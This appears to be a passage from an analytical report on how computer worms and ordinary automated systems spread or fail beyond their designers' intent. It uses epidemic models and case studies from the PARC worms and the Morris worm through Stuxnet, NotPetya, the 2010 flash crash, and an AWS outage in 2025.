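The size of an outbreak can depend as much on where it starts as on the infection rate. In the network with one hub, suppose the virus crosses each connection with a probability of 0.009, just below the threshold. Draief and colleagues' formulas give an average of about 91 infected machines if the outbreak begins at the hub, and fewer than two if it begins anywhere else.

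### Measuring an outbreak with unused addresses

A virus that travels by email follows its victims' address books, which nobody can map completely. A worm that tries Internet addresses at random can reach any exposed machine directly. The simplest equation is therefore most likely to work for such worms, which are also the easiest to measure.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes the network telescope, which researchers use to measure outbreaks by recording all traffic to a large block of Internet addresses that no machine uses. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, whatever arrives is a mistake, a scan or a side effect of an attack. A worm that is equally likely to pick any address sends about 1/256 of its probes to a block containing 1/256 of all addresses, so researchers can use the recorded traffic to estimate the worm's traffic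 across the whole Internet.

For *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) used a telescope of that size and two much smaller ones. An infected machine sent about 11 probes per second, so it would typically hit the large telescope within half a minute. The telescope could record only when a machine's first probe arrived, not when the machine became infected. The outbreak also interfered with the measurement. At 16:30 UTC on the main day, as the infection rate was peaking, a filter meant to relieve congestion on the campus network cut off the detailed recording. The researchers had to fill the gap with less complete records.

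The number of infected addresses can also exceed the number of infected machines, because many Internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects. During two weeks in August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. The address count can be too low when several infected machines share one public address.

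### Code Red

Code Red infected Microsoft web-server software for which a repair had been available since June 2001. Its first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because of a mistake in how it chose targets. Programs normally compute random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Code Red's author had given every copy the same seeds, so each newly infected machine worked through the same lists of addresses as the one before it and mostly tried machines that were already infected or could not be infected. The telescope recorded machine after machine probing the same 23 of its addresses.

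At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a second version began to spread that was essentially the same program but with a varying seed. It infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, peaking at about 2,000 per minute. A model fitted to the first version's growth would have been almost useless for predicting the second's.

Moore and colleagues compared their count with a logistic curve that assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines, a β of 1.6 per hour and a midpoint at 16:00. The curve fitted reasonably well, especially during the exponential growth between 11:00 and 16:30. After that it departed from the data, partly because people were repairing or isolating machines and partly because the worm's code made it stop spreading at midnight.

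In this model, the number of infected machines doubles every 26 minutes when β is 1.6. The later papers on Slammer give Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes, but that is the average time one copy takes to make another at that rate. The population doubles sooner because the new copies start copying themselves before that time is up.

### Adding human response and congestion

Stuart Staniford and colleagues had earlier fitted the same equation with a β of 1.8 and concluded that Code Red had infected almost every available target by 19:00. Zou and colleagues noticed that the number of probes then fell for the last five hours of the day. The simple equation cannot produce a fall because it has no term for machines that stop being infected.

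Their two-factor model adds human response and congestion. People clean infected machines, and they also repair machines that the worm has not yet reached, at a rate that rises as more infections draw attention to it. Meanwhile the worm's traffic overloads routers and slows its own search for targets. If s is the fraction of machines that are still vulnerable and uninfected, the fraction currently infected changes as

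di/dt = β₀(1 − i)³si − δi

where β₀ is the initial rate of infection. The cubed term represents congestion, and when 30% of machines are infected it cuts the rate to about a third of its initial value. A separate equation reduces s as people repair machines. The resulting curve rises, peaks and then declines, much as the measured number of active machines did. It implies that only about 60% of vulnerable machines had been infected by 19:00.

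The two models give similar early growth but differ on whether the worm was running out of targets, because a small population that is nearly all infected can produce much the same curve as a larger one in which infection has slowed. The two-factor model fits better, but this is only moderate evidence for its explanation, since Zou and colleagues chose its constants to match the data. They also had independent signs of both effects in the model. Router manufacturers reported crashes, and the telescope data suggested that more than 150,000 machines had stopped probing before midnight.

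Some of those machines may have been switched off. Moore and colleagues found that in August the number of infected machines followed office hours, rising at about eight in the morning and falling as people went home. The last five hours before midnight UTC on 19 July included late afternoon and evening on the east coast of the United States, and 44% of the infected machines were American. The two-factor model would count a computer switched off for the night as if it had been cleaned.

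### Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. Each copy initially infected seven machines per minute, give or take one. They give a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, but as with Code Red, that figure is the time one copy took to make another. In the logistic model, at seven infections per minute per copy, the number of infected machines initially doubles about every six seconds.

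The logistic curve fitted "extremely well" at first, but then the probe rate abruptly levelled off. After about three minutes the worm was sending 55 million probes per second. It had filled many of the network links it depended on, and some networks had failed completely. New copies had to compete with old ones for the remaining capacity. If the growth rate β had stayed at seven per minute, the worm could have spread from a single copy to 90% of 75,000 machines in about two minutes.

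Like the first Code Red, Slammer had a faulty random-number generator, but the effects were different. Its author's mistakes confined each copy to a limited set of addresses, so many copies could never have reached particular parts of the Internet. But the copies started from well-varied seeds and together covered all addresses about evenly, so the worm as a whole behaved much as its author presumably intended.

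The fault affected the measurements more, because many infected machines never probed the telescopes. Researchers therefore could not count infections directly during the first minutes and estimated them from the total rate of probes. The 74,856 addresses they recorded in the first half hour are a minimum count of infected machines.

Human response, one of the two factors in Zou and colleagues' model, did almost nothing to limit Slammer's spread. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved congestion, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Researchers have since used epidemic equations to simulate how quickly a quarantine would need to act.

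### Forecasts before and after release

Epidemic models correctly anticipated the general pattern of both outbreaks, in which growth is exponential at first and slows as targets or network capacity run out. Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver had also predicted very fast worms on theoretical grounds before Slammer appeared. Predicting the course of a particular worm requires values for β and the number of vulnerable machines, which in these studies came from the outbreak itself. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that finding such values beforehand needs further research.

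An advance calculation of β for Code Red could have been too high by a factor of nearly two. In principle, β is the number of addresses that a copy tries per hour multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Sellke and colleagues use six addresses per second, which gives 1.8 per hour, in line with the fits. Moore and colleagues observed 11 probes per second, which would give 3.3. The two rates may differ because machines repeat connection requests that receive no answer, so several probes can go to the same address.

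The number of vulnerable machines was even harder to know. A survey in June 2001 had counted about six million web servers running the affected software, and Zou and colleagues assumed that fewer than two million were online on 19 July. The worm infected about 360,000 machines. A forecaster who took two million as the number of targets would have overestimated both the possible size of the outbreak and β more than fivefold. Many of the infected machines were not ordinary web servers, and Moore and colleagues suspect that they were office computers whose users did not know the server software was running.

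Once these numbers have been measured during an outbreak, forecasts of scale can be fairly good. Analysts knew from reading Code Red's code that it would start spreading again on 1 August, which no epidemic equation could have predicted. A survey of the machines infected in July found that about 32% had been repaired by then, which would have left roughly 244,000 vulnerable. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day. The figures are close, given that changing addresses inflate such counts, but this comparison uses figures from after the event, and nobody published it as a forecast in advance.

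The equations do not predict damage to anything outside the population they model. Code Red's unusual requests crashed or restarted routers, printers and other devices that it could not infect. Slammer contained no instructions to cause damage, but its traffic disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights. Foreseeing those failures would have required knowing which services shared a network link with an infected database, and how each would behave when the link was full.

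## Programs that spread further than their authors meant

Case reports can give some evidence of how far an author expected a program to spread, whereas an epidemic curve shows only how far it did spread. This section compares six programs that appeared between 1978 and 2017. Five had some kind of built-in limit, but most of these limits applied to one copy, one machine or one moment and did little to restrain the program's total spread.

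### The Xerox PARC worms

John Shoch wrote his first worm to save labour. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Viruses Can Be Healthy for Innovation* recounts that he was writing a doctoral thesis on traffic in PARC's local network and needed about 100 computers to send data at once. Loading the test program by hand would have taken hours, so he wrote a program that found idle machines and loaded them. He then made the program self-replicating by giving each machine the ability to pass it on.

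Shoch and Hupp built several limits into the worm besides the ban on writing to disks. Every segment carried a number that set how many machines the worm should occupy. A segment could take over a computer only if the computer reported that it was idle and accepted a request to restart from the network. Users could take a machine back at any time by restarting it.

One night in 1978, a small worm running only to test its control mechanism crashed dozens of machines. Colleagues who found them the next morning were not alarmed at first, according to the Los Angeles Times, because those computers often crashed for no reason. But when somebody restarted a machine and left it idle, it soon crashed again. Shoch and Hupp could not tell which machines still held working segments, and some were in locked rooms. They sent a stop signal they had prepared in advance, which ended all worm activity but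 left about 100 crashed machines around the building.

A worm with a fixed size could still crash many machines because the limit applied only to segments that were running and reporting. If a corrupted copy crashed every machine it reached, as Shoch and Hupp suspected, the worm never got closer to its full size and kept looking for more machines. A worm of three segments could crash 100 machines this way without ever having more than three segments running. Nobody could restart a crashed machine over the network, so each one stayed down until someone restarted it in person.

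The two researchers then revised the control rules. Some worms had replaced a segment after a single lost message, while others had reacted so slowly that they died out. The researchers made segments exchange more information, and a segment that kept having trouble receiving messages from the others would treat itself as faulty and shut down. A separate program monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that outgrew its limits. After this test period, the worms ran without a fault until somebody stopped them, in one case for more than a month.

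There is little doubt about what the designers intended. They described it in a paper that also reports their embarrassment, and they went on to build useful worms, including an alarm clock that telephoned people.

### Christmas Tree EXEC

In December 1987 a student at the Clausthal University of Technology in West Germany wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree and a seasonal greeting on the screen. It also read the user's address book and a log of the user's file exchanges with other people, and sent itself to everyone listed in either. The student reportedly meant it as a greeting for friends.

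The program had no limit on the number of copies. The only check on its spread was that a recipient had to run it, so it was not a worm in the strict sense, although many accounts call it one. This check was weak because the greeting came from somebody the recipient knew. The program spread from the university through academic networks in Europe and North America and into IBM's internal network, where the copies crowded out ordinary traffic until staff cleared them away.

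The student may have assumed, wrongly, that a message to friends would stay among friends. Suppose that each user's files listed 50 people and that one recipient in ten ran the program. Each run would then lead to five more, a reproduction number of five. The fourth generation would consist of 625 runs, which alone would send 31,250 messages. The messages burdened the network even when recipients didn't open them.

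The harmless purpose is plausible, since the program did nothing to its users' files except read them. But the evidence is second-hand, and a student facing an angry university had a strong reason to say the program was meant for friends.

### The Morris worm

According to the Second Circuit, Robert Morris wanted to demonstrate the weakness of network security with a program that would spread widely without drawing attention. He designed it to use little computing time so people could keep working normally.

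Two features should have prevented copies from piling up. A new copy checked whether the machine already had one, and if so, one of the two, chosen at random, quit. A copy also disappeared when the machine shut down, which typically happened every week or two.

Morris worried, however, that other programmers would protect their machines by making them report falsely that a copy was already present. He therefore added an exception, though accounts of it differ. According to the court, the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time it received the answer "yes". Spafford, and Eichin and Rochlis (1989) in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, examined the code and found that a new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check. The code is the better authority, but in either version about one in seven copies arriving at an infected machine stayed for good.

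The worm began to spread on the evening of 2 November 1988. Cornell's mail logs show it running at about 5 p.m., but the Cornell commission, as Meredith reports, put the release shortly after 7:26 p.m. The court found that Morris had started it from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to disguise where it came from.

According to Spafford's chronology, the worm reached the University of Utah's gateway, the machine connecting the university to other networks, at 11:49 p.m. Within an hour the gateway's load average, a measure of how many programs are waiting for the processor, rose to 100, when a normal load was below ten. Princeton's main computer crashed when its load reached 68. At Purdue, Spafford's machine was too slow to display his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He thought an old hardware fault had returned and asked for a restart.

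Morris soon saw that the worm was reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected, and he contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. the friend anonymously posted instructions for stopping it. The PARC worms could be stopped by a signal, but this one had no stop command, so the instructions had to travel as ordinary mail through the network that the worm was disrupting. Eichin and Rochlis found that the message sat at one relay for 20 hours and took another six to reach MIT. Many sites had meanwhile switched off their mail to protect themselves. Eichin and Rochlis consider this a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and those sites could no longer receive the repairs.

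Dealing with the worm cost each installation between $200 and more than $53,000, by the estimates that the court cites.

### Seventy arrivals, ten permanent copies

Suppose the worm arrives 70 times at a machine that already has a copy. On average, ten of the new copies skip the check for existing copies and stay, though chance usually varies this number between about four and 16. In each of the other 60 cases, the new copy finds an existing one and one of the two quits, so the total doesn't change. The check therefore makes copies accumulate seven times more slowly but never stops them, and only a restart clears the machine.

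The safety of the design thus depended on how many copies arrived between restarts. If a machine restarted once a week and could carry five extra copies without anybody noticing, it could absorb 35 arrivals a week, or five a day. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department recorded more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m., or about 30 an hour. If all of them had succeeded, they would have left about 32 permanent copies.

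A simplified calculation helps explain why there were so many arrivals. If each copy in a cluster of n machines infects every other machine once, it causes n − 1 arrivals. One in seven arrivals is permanent, so the reproduction number for permanent copies is (n − 1)/7, which is above one in any cluster of more than eight machines. In a cluster of 50, each permanent copy leads to seven more, and those lead to 49, until the machines are too busy to continue. Real copies did not reach every neighbour, but they could infect the same machine again because each copy erased its record of infected machines after 12 hours.

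*The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) reports that in some organisations every machine seemed to be trying to infect every other, so the number of attempts grew with the square of the number of machines.

The calculation also assumes that the check worked, but it often failed. Eichin and Rochlis found that two copies had to exchange messages within a time limit, which a slow machine could easily miss, and the new copy then stayed. If several copies started on a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of one another, later arrivals could detect only one of them, and the others could keep running without any further check. Even a copy that lost the draw collected its lists of targets and tried a large number of passwords before quitting.

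Each additional copy therefore slowed the machine, which let more copies past the check. The same kind of loop overloads a server whose clients keep resending their requests. A limit that depends on a quick response is weakest under heavy load, when limiting the worm mattered most.

Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the faulty timing. Nobody measured how much each contributed. Either alone would have caused some copies to accumulate, so correcting only one would not have made the design safe.

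According to the court, Morris underestimated how often a machine would be asked whether it already had a copy of the worm. He had little to base an estimate on. Orman points out that the models of the time used the rate at which people exchanged software, which had no bearing on a worm that moved by itself. An ordinary trial would not have helped much either. Cornell's mail logs show that somebody was testing one of the worm's ways in from 19 October, two weeks before the release, but such a test can only show that a copy gets in, not how many will arrive once thousands of machines are sending them.

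### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

The figure of 6,000 infected machines, which appears in most accounts of the Morris worm, began as a guess. Toohey (2025) still gives it as a fact in *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988*.

On the evening after the worm's release, a television crew interviewed two members of MIT's staff. They said that the Internet had 60,000 computers, a figure from a conference talk the month before, and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% rate "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that the same rate across the whole Internet would mean 6,000 infected machines, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000.

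Graham (2005), in *The Submarine*, claims he was present when people made up the number by guessing that the worm had infected 10% of 60,000 computers. Graham was a friend of Morris and not a neutral witness, but the MIT account gives the same calculation. Graham adds that nobody can now find the true number, because people got rid of the worm by restarting their machines, which destroyed all traces of it.

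Spafford's estimates of how many machines the worm infected have changed. Spafford's paper on the incident put the share at less than 5%, which would be fewer than 3,000 machines. Fifteen years after the event, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, also by Spafford, gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, citing "some estimates". Orman's estimate is at least one computer in 20. Local reports do not settle the number, because the worm spread so unevenly. SRI International, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines in one of its centres and found the worm on between a third and a half of them, whereas all the machines the worm attacked at the University of Pennsylvania resisted it.

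A designer or defender fitting an epidemic model to this outbreak would therefore have to use an invented number. By contrast, a network telescope recorded the Code Red worm's arrivals machine by machine.

### What Morris expected

Morris certainly meant the worm to spread. There is better evidence about whether he also meant it to overload machines than about his motives in general.

At the 1990 trial, Morris's lawyer argued that the rate of reinfection was an accident, and Morris apologised on the stand, according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*. A defendant would call it an accident in any case, but Spafford had already suggested, from the code alone and in a paper for a 1989 conference, that the one-in-seven rule might be there to defeat a fake copy, which is the reason the court later accepted. The worm also tried to hide by disguising its name,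 deleting its files and regularly replacing its running process with a fresh one. It would be odd to work so hard to hide the worm and then deliberately halt machines, which was how people noticed it.

Some evidence suggests that the disruption was intended. Spafford thought it possible that Morris had meant to clog the Internet, and mentions code comments reported by the Cornell commission that suggested "even more sinister possibilities". The commission considered the act out of character because Morris had earlier tried to improve security at Harvard and elsewhere. It also found a message from Graham, sent a week before the release, asking for news of the "brilliant project". The message shows that there was some planning, but not what the plan was.

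Toohey gives another purpose, to count the computers on the Internet. The worm was supposed to send a message to Berkeley about once in every 15 infections, but failed to. The message would fit this purpose, since a program at Berkeley could have collected the results. Spafford considered that possibility but knew of no such program, and thought the message might equally have been meant to cast suspicion on Berkeley.

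Morris probably did not intend the overload. He is still as responsible as the commission found him to be, because he released a program he had no way to recall.

### Welchia

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread among Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, but many owners had not installed the patch. About a week after Blaster appeared, an unknown author released Welchia, also known as Nachi, which entered machines through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer.

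Welchia's author programmed it to remove itself once the machine's clock reached 2004, and left a message in the code announcing this. The worm also checked whether there was a machine at an address before trying to enter it, which looks like a way to avoid wasted attempts.

These checks caused much of the trouble. Each was a tiny message, but every copy sent a great many, and together they congested the networks of large organisations, disrupting Air Canada's check-in systems and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. The end date did not prevent this, because it was more than four months away and the congestion came within days.

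Welchia's author seems to have judged the program by its effect on each machine it entered. By that measure it was arguably an improvement, apart from the unannounced restart. But that measure left out the network, where every machine that Welchia repaired became another source of traffic. Slammer, which had no useful function, had caused the same problem seven months earlier.

The code is fairly good evidence that Welchia's author wanted to remove Blaster and wanted Welchia to expire, but it does not show why. Nobody has publicly established who wrote Welchia, and someone trying to take machines from a rival could have written much of the same program.

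### Stuxnet

Stuxnet had a much narrower purpose. Analysts agree that its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where it altered the speed of centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. The plant's control systems had no direct connection to the Internet, so the worm had to travel on USB drives and through local networks.

Stuxnet had more built-in limits than any other malicious program described here. Its destructive code ran only if it found particular industrial controllers in a particular arrangement. An infected USB drive could pass the worm to three computers, after which the worm erased itself from the drive. The worm was programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

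A Belarusian antivirus company found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. By late September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The limit on damage still seems to have held. Siemens, which made the controllers, reported infections at other customers' plants but no harm to production.

The limit of three computers per drive could not have held the total down. If each infected computer passes the worm to only one drive, and that drive infects three more computers, the reproduction number is three. At that rate, the tenth generation alone would contain 59,049 new infections. The limit also did not apply to copying across local networks. It may have slowed the worm and made it harder to notice, but it could not stop the worm from spreading between Natanz and the rest of the world.

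There are two main accounts of why Stuxnet spread so far. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built the worm and that a programming error let it escape. By his account, it got onto an engineer's computer at Natanz and spread when the engineer connected the computer to the Internet. Some of the American officials blamed a change they believed the Israelis had made.

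Symantec's evidence suggests that the worm was already circulating outside the plant. Each copy recorded the machines it had passed through, and these records led back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers had apparently infected these organisations first, hoping that somebody would carry the worm into Natanz. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, argued in 2013 that the wider spread was no accident. Infected machines that could reach the Internet reported to the attackers' servers, so the attackers must have expected the worm to reach some bystanders and were monitoring its spread.

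Both accounts could be partly true, because a worm can enter a plant through contractors and leave again on a laptop. The records inside the copies are better evidence than the recollections of officials whom nobody can question, some of whom were blaming a partner. Those records support the view that the attackers knowingly gave up control for a better chance of reaching the target. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation, so it is impossible to say how much spread they considered acceptable.

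### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a program called NotPetya disabled computers across Ukraine. It posed as ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, but gave victims no workable way to recover their files. It arrived through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that businesses used to file their taxes. The British and American governments attributed the attack to the Russian military in February 2018, and Russia denied it.

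The choice of M.E.Doc limited NotPetya's spread, because hardly anybody without business in Ukraine would have the software. NotPetya was also limited because it spread through the local networks of the organisations it entered and did not search the whole Internet for victims. WannaCry had searched the whole Internet six weeks earlier, and it spread until a researcher activated its kill switch.

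NotPetya nevertheless reached the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other multinationals. Maersk and Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The journalist Andy Greenberg traced Maersk's infection to a single computer in its Odesa office on which somebody had installed M.E.Doc. From there the program could reach the company's machines around the world, because they were all effectively on one local network. Limiting the program to local networks did not confine it to one country, because multinationals' networks cross borders.

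The security company ESET concluded within days that the attackers had underestimated how far the program would spread. The victims included Russian companies, among them the oil producer Rosneft, which fits a misjudgement better than a plan. Craig Williams of Cisco, whose team had investigated the attack, disagreed. He told Greenberg that he saw it as a warning to anyone who did business in Ukraine, and that calling it an accident was wishful thinking.

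ESET's own later findings weaken the case that the spread abroad was a simple oversight. The attackers had been inside M.E.Doc's update system for weeks, and their software collected the official registration numbers of the companies that used M.E.Doc, so they could see that some were foreign. They could not learn from this how those companies' internal networks were laid out, so the scale of the damage may well have surprised them. But they could have foreseen some foreign damage from the information they had, and they went ahead. The evidence more strongly suggests that they accepted this damage than that they failed to foresee it, but it does not show that they aimed for worldwide damage.

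### What case reports leave out

These six cases are famous because something went wrong. The PARC worms also ran for weeks without trouble, but readers know this only because Shoch and Hupp mentioned it in the same paper as the night of crashes.

The published record can be heavily biased towards failures. Suppose programmers release 1,000 self-replicating programs and ten spread further than intended. If somebody writes up all ten failures but only one in 100 of the other programs, the literature will contain about 20 cases, half of them failures. A reader who treated those cases as a fair sample would estimate the failure rate at 50% instead of the true 1%.

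Nobody knows the real proportions, but there were certainly many quiet programs, including the known viruses that never appeared in Kephart and White's incidents. Others were discovered by chance. Spafford learned from private correspondence that the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had written self-reproducing programs for laboratory computers around 1970. Viruses for the Apple II existed by 1980, but the first few circulated only within a small group. Shoch and Hupp compiled their history of Arpanet programs with help from friends and warned that it was probably incomplete and not fully accurate.

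The public record of secret programs also leans towards those that got out of hand, because more restrained ones are harder to find. Morris wanted a worm that nobody would notice, and if his check had worked, there might have been no investigation, trial or case report. An earlier version of Stuxnet, which could spread only through the control software's project files, was in circulation by 2007. Symantec identified it in 2013, more than two years after the version that spread widely had become world news.

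Even a famous failure may be poorly recorded. Orman lists basic questions about the 1988 worm that nobody answered, such as which of its methods worked best and whether a few user accounts were responsible for most of its spread. Individual sites repaired their own machines and moved on, and nobody mapped the worm's overall progress. At MIT, routine deletion of old logs removed some of the evidence before Eichin and Rochlis could examine it.

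The well-documented night at PARC is enough to show that limiting a worm's size does not limit the number of machines it can disable, however many other worms ran safely. But a single case cannot be used to estimate how likely the next worm is to do the same.

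## Failures of ordinary automation in networks, markets and data centres

On 27 October 1980 the Arpanet became unusable for several hours, although nobody had attacked it and none of its programs was designed to copy itself. Its machines had disrupted one another by following rules that usually worked well. A telephone network, a financial market and a cloud-computing service later failed in similar ways.

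### The Arpanet, October 1980

The Arpanet's traffic passed through small computers called IMPs, which sent one another routing updates about the state of their lines. In *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, Rosen (1981) reconstructed the failure for Bolt Beranek and Newman, which ran the network.

Each IMP issued between one and 12 updates a minute. An IMP that received an update it had not seen before sent it to all its neighbours, so the update usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. IMPs recognised old updates by their sequence numbers, which ran from 0 to 63 and then restarted at 0. Because the numbers restarted, IMPs treated update n as later than update m if n was higher by 32 or less, or lower by more than 32. For example, they treated 3 as later than 60.

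On the day of the failure, three updates from the same machine, IMP 50, were circulating with the numbers 8, 40 and 44. By the rule, 44 is later than 40 because it is higher by 4, and 40 is later than 8 because it is higher by exactly 32. But 8 is also later than 44, because it is lower by 36. An IMP that had accepted 8 would therefore accept 40, then 44, then 8 again, and keep repeating the cycle, passing on each update every time.

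When Rosen's team examined the memory of several IMPs, they found it almost full of these three updates, queued in that order. The IMPs had too little capacity left to exchange the short messages that confirmed their lines were working, so they treated the lines as dead.

The IMPs copied the updates much as they might have spread a worm, although the updates were data and could not copy themselves. The limit of 12 updates a minute did not help, because it restricted how often an IMP could issue updates, not how often other IMPs could pass them on. IMP 50 was not even connected during the outage.

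The three numbers should never have existed at the same time. In binary they are 101100, 101000 and 001000, so the second and third each match the number before except that a single 1 has become a 0. Since the updates were otherwise identical, Rosen inferred that a faulty machine had twice lost a bit while resending one update. The IMPs checked updates for errors in transit, but when they had to resend an update, they rebuilt it from tables in memory, which they did not check. The designers had thought that a fault that might occur once a year did not justify the overhead of checking the tables. The hardware had its own check for lost bits, but operators had turned it off because it raised too many false alarms.

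Restarting a single IMP did not help because its neighbours sent it the bad updates again. Restarting every IMP at once would have cleared the problem immediately, but the machines were mostly unattended and the control centre could reach them only through the failing network. The engineers found a fix within an hour, which was to make every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50, but they took several more hours to deliver it. Eight years later, instructions for stopping the Morris worm were delayed in much the same way.

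Rosen's team then changed "32 or less" in the rule to "less than 32". With this change, 40 is no longer later than 8, so an IMP that has accepted 8 keeps it and the cycle stops. The numbers 0, 21 and 42 would still form a cycle, but a single number that kept losing bits could not produce all three. Rosen did not guarantee that the change would prevent related problems.

### AT&T, January 1990

AT&T (1990) traced its failure to a minor hardware problem in a New York switch, one of the large computers that routed long-distance calls. At about 2:30 p.m. on 15 January, the switch stopped taking new calls for a few seconds while it reset itself, and it notified the switches connected to it. This procedure was routine, and callers did not normally notice it.

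When the New York switch resumed sending calls, the first call to reach each neighbouring switch caused a processor there to record that New York was back in service. Because of a software flaw, two calls arriving within a hundredth of a second of each other during the next several seconds could damage that processor's data and force it to restart. A duplicate processor then took over, but it had the same flaw, and a second pair of closely spaced calls could disable it too. *All Circuits are Busy Now* explains that when a switch that had failed this way recovered, it began sending its backlog of calls and set off the same failure in others.

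Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that many of the network's 114 switches froze and about half of all long-distance calls failed to connect for much of the afternoon and night. AT&T cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m. The failure persisted as a worm does, because each recovering switch disabled on average at least one more.

The flaw had been in every switch since mid-December, when AT&T installed an update meant to make switches reach a backup signalling network faster. AT&T had tested the update in laboratories, and said nobody could have predicted the combination of events that exposed the flaw. Traffic that Monday was lighter than usual, but the flaw depended on how closely calls followed one another. If the vulnerable period lasts four seconds and calls arrive at random, the chance that two arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other is about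 98% at ten calls per second and about 4% at one call per second. A test with light traffic would therefore usually miss the problem.

A test could have revealed the AT&T failure beforehand if somebody had thought to send closely spaced calls from a switch that had just recovered. AT&T had an interest in calling the failure unpredictable, but its engineers reproduced it in the laboratory once they had found the faulty code.

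### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next 15 minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that no news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes.

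*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the staff account of an investigation by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to that account, a mutual-fund company wanted to protect itself against falling share prices, so it used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders and others absorbed the first sales, but by 2:45 p.m. the remaining buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's safety system then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and began to recover.

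A limit based on trading volume can let a program sell more when demand has not grown, because volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 change hands. If rapid reselling doubles the volume to 40,000, it will sell 3,600, even though nobody new wants to keep the contracts.

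Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency traders, the most active of the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. The relationship between these traders' holdings and prices did not change significantly as the market fell. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000, and prices dropped further.

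*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. This conclusion is compatible with the later finding, because the same trading habits can be harmless in a calm market and damaging when almost nobody is buying. Someone monitoring these accounts for unusual behaviour might therefore have noticed nothing wrong.

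CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the importance of the large order. It pointed out that the order made up less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and that more than half of it sold while prices were rising. Others therefore did most of the selling in the worst minutes, but they may have been reselling contracts they had bought from the large seller. CME Group was also defending its own market, which it said had functioned properly all day.

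Aldrich and colleagues found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. But they noticed that reports of some trades arrived increasingly late as the crash began, and that prices started to recover just after the system began labelling those reports as delayed. They could not tell whether the delays drove traders away or resulted from the rush. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, offer "suggestive evidence" for another cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets aligned. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares that first showed this breakdown were also the first to crash.

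The crash is an imperfect example of failure without malice. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao, a London-based trader, admitted to manipulating the E-mini market that day with large sell orders he intended to cancel. These orders made up between 20% and 29% of all sell orders waiting in the market. But he was trying to create price swings he could profit from, and his program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute or two before the steepest fall.

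Sarao admitted, as part of a settlement, that he contributed to an imbalance of orders, but this does not establish that the crash depended on him. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices, and considered it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. Nobody can rerun the day to settle the question, and the code of most of the trading programs involved is secret.

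### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with two copies of the same program, each carrying out its normal task. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the company keeps the network addresses of DynamoDB, a large database service, up to date. One program regularly writes a new plan that assigns addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. AWS runs three copies so that the service keeps working if one fails.

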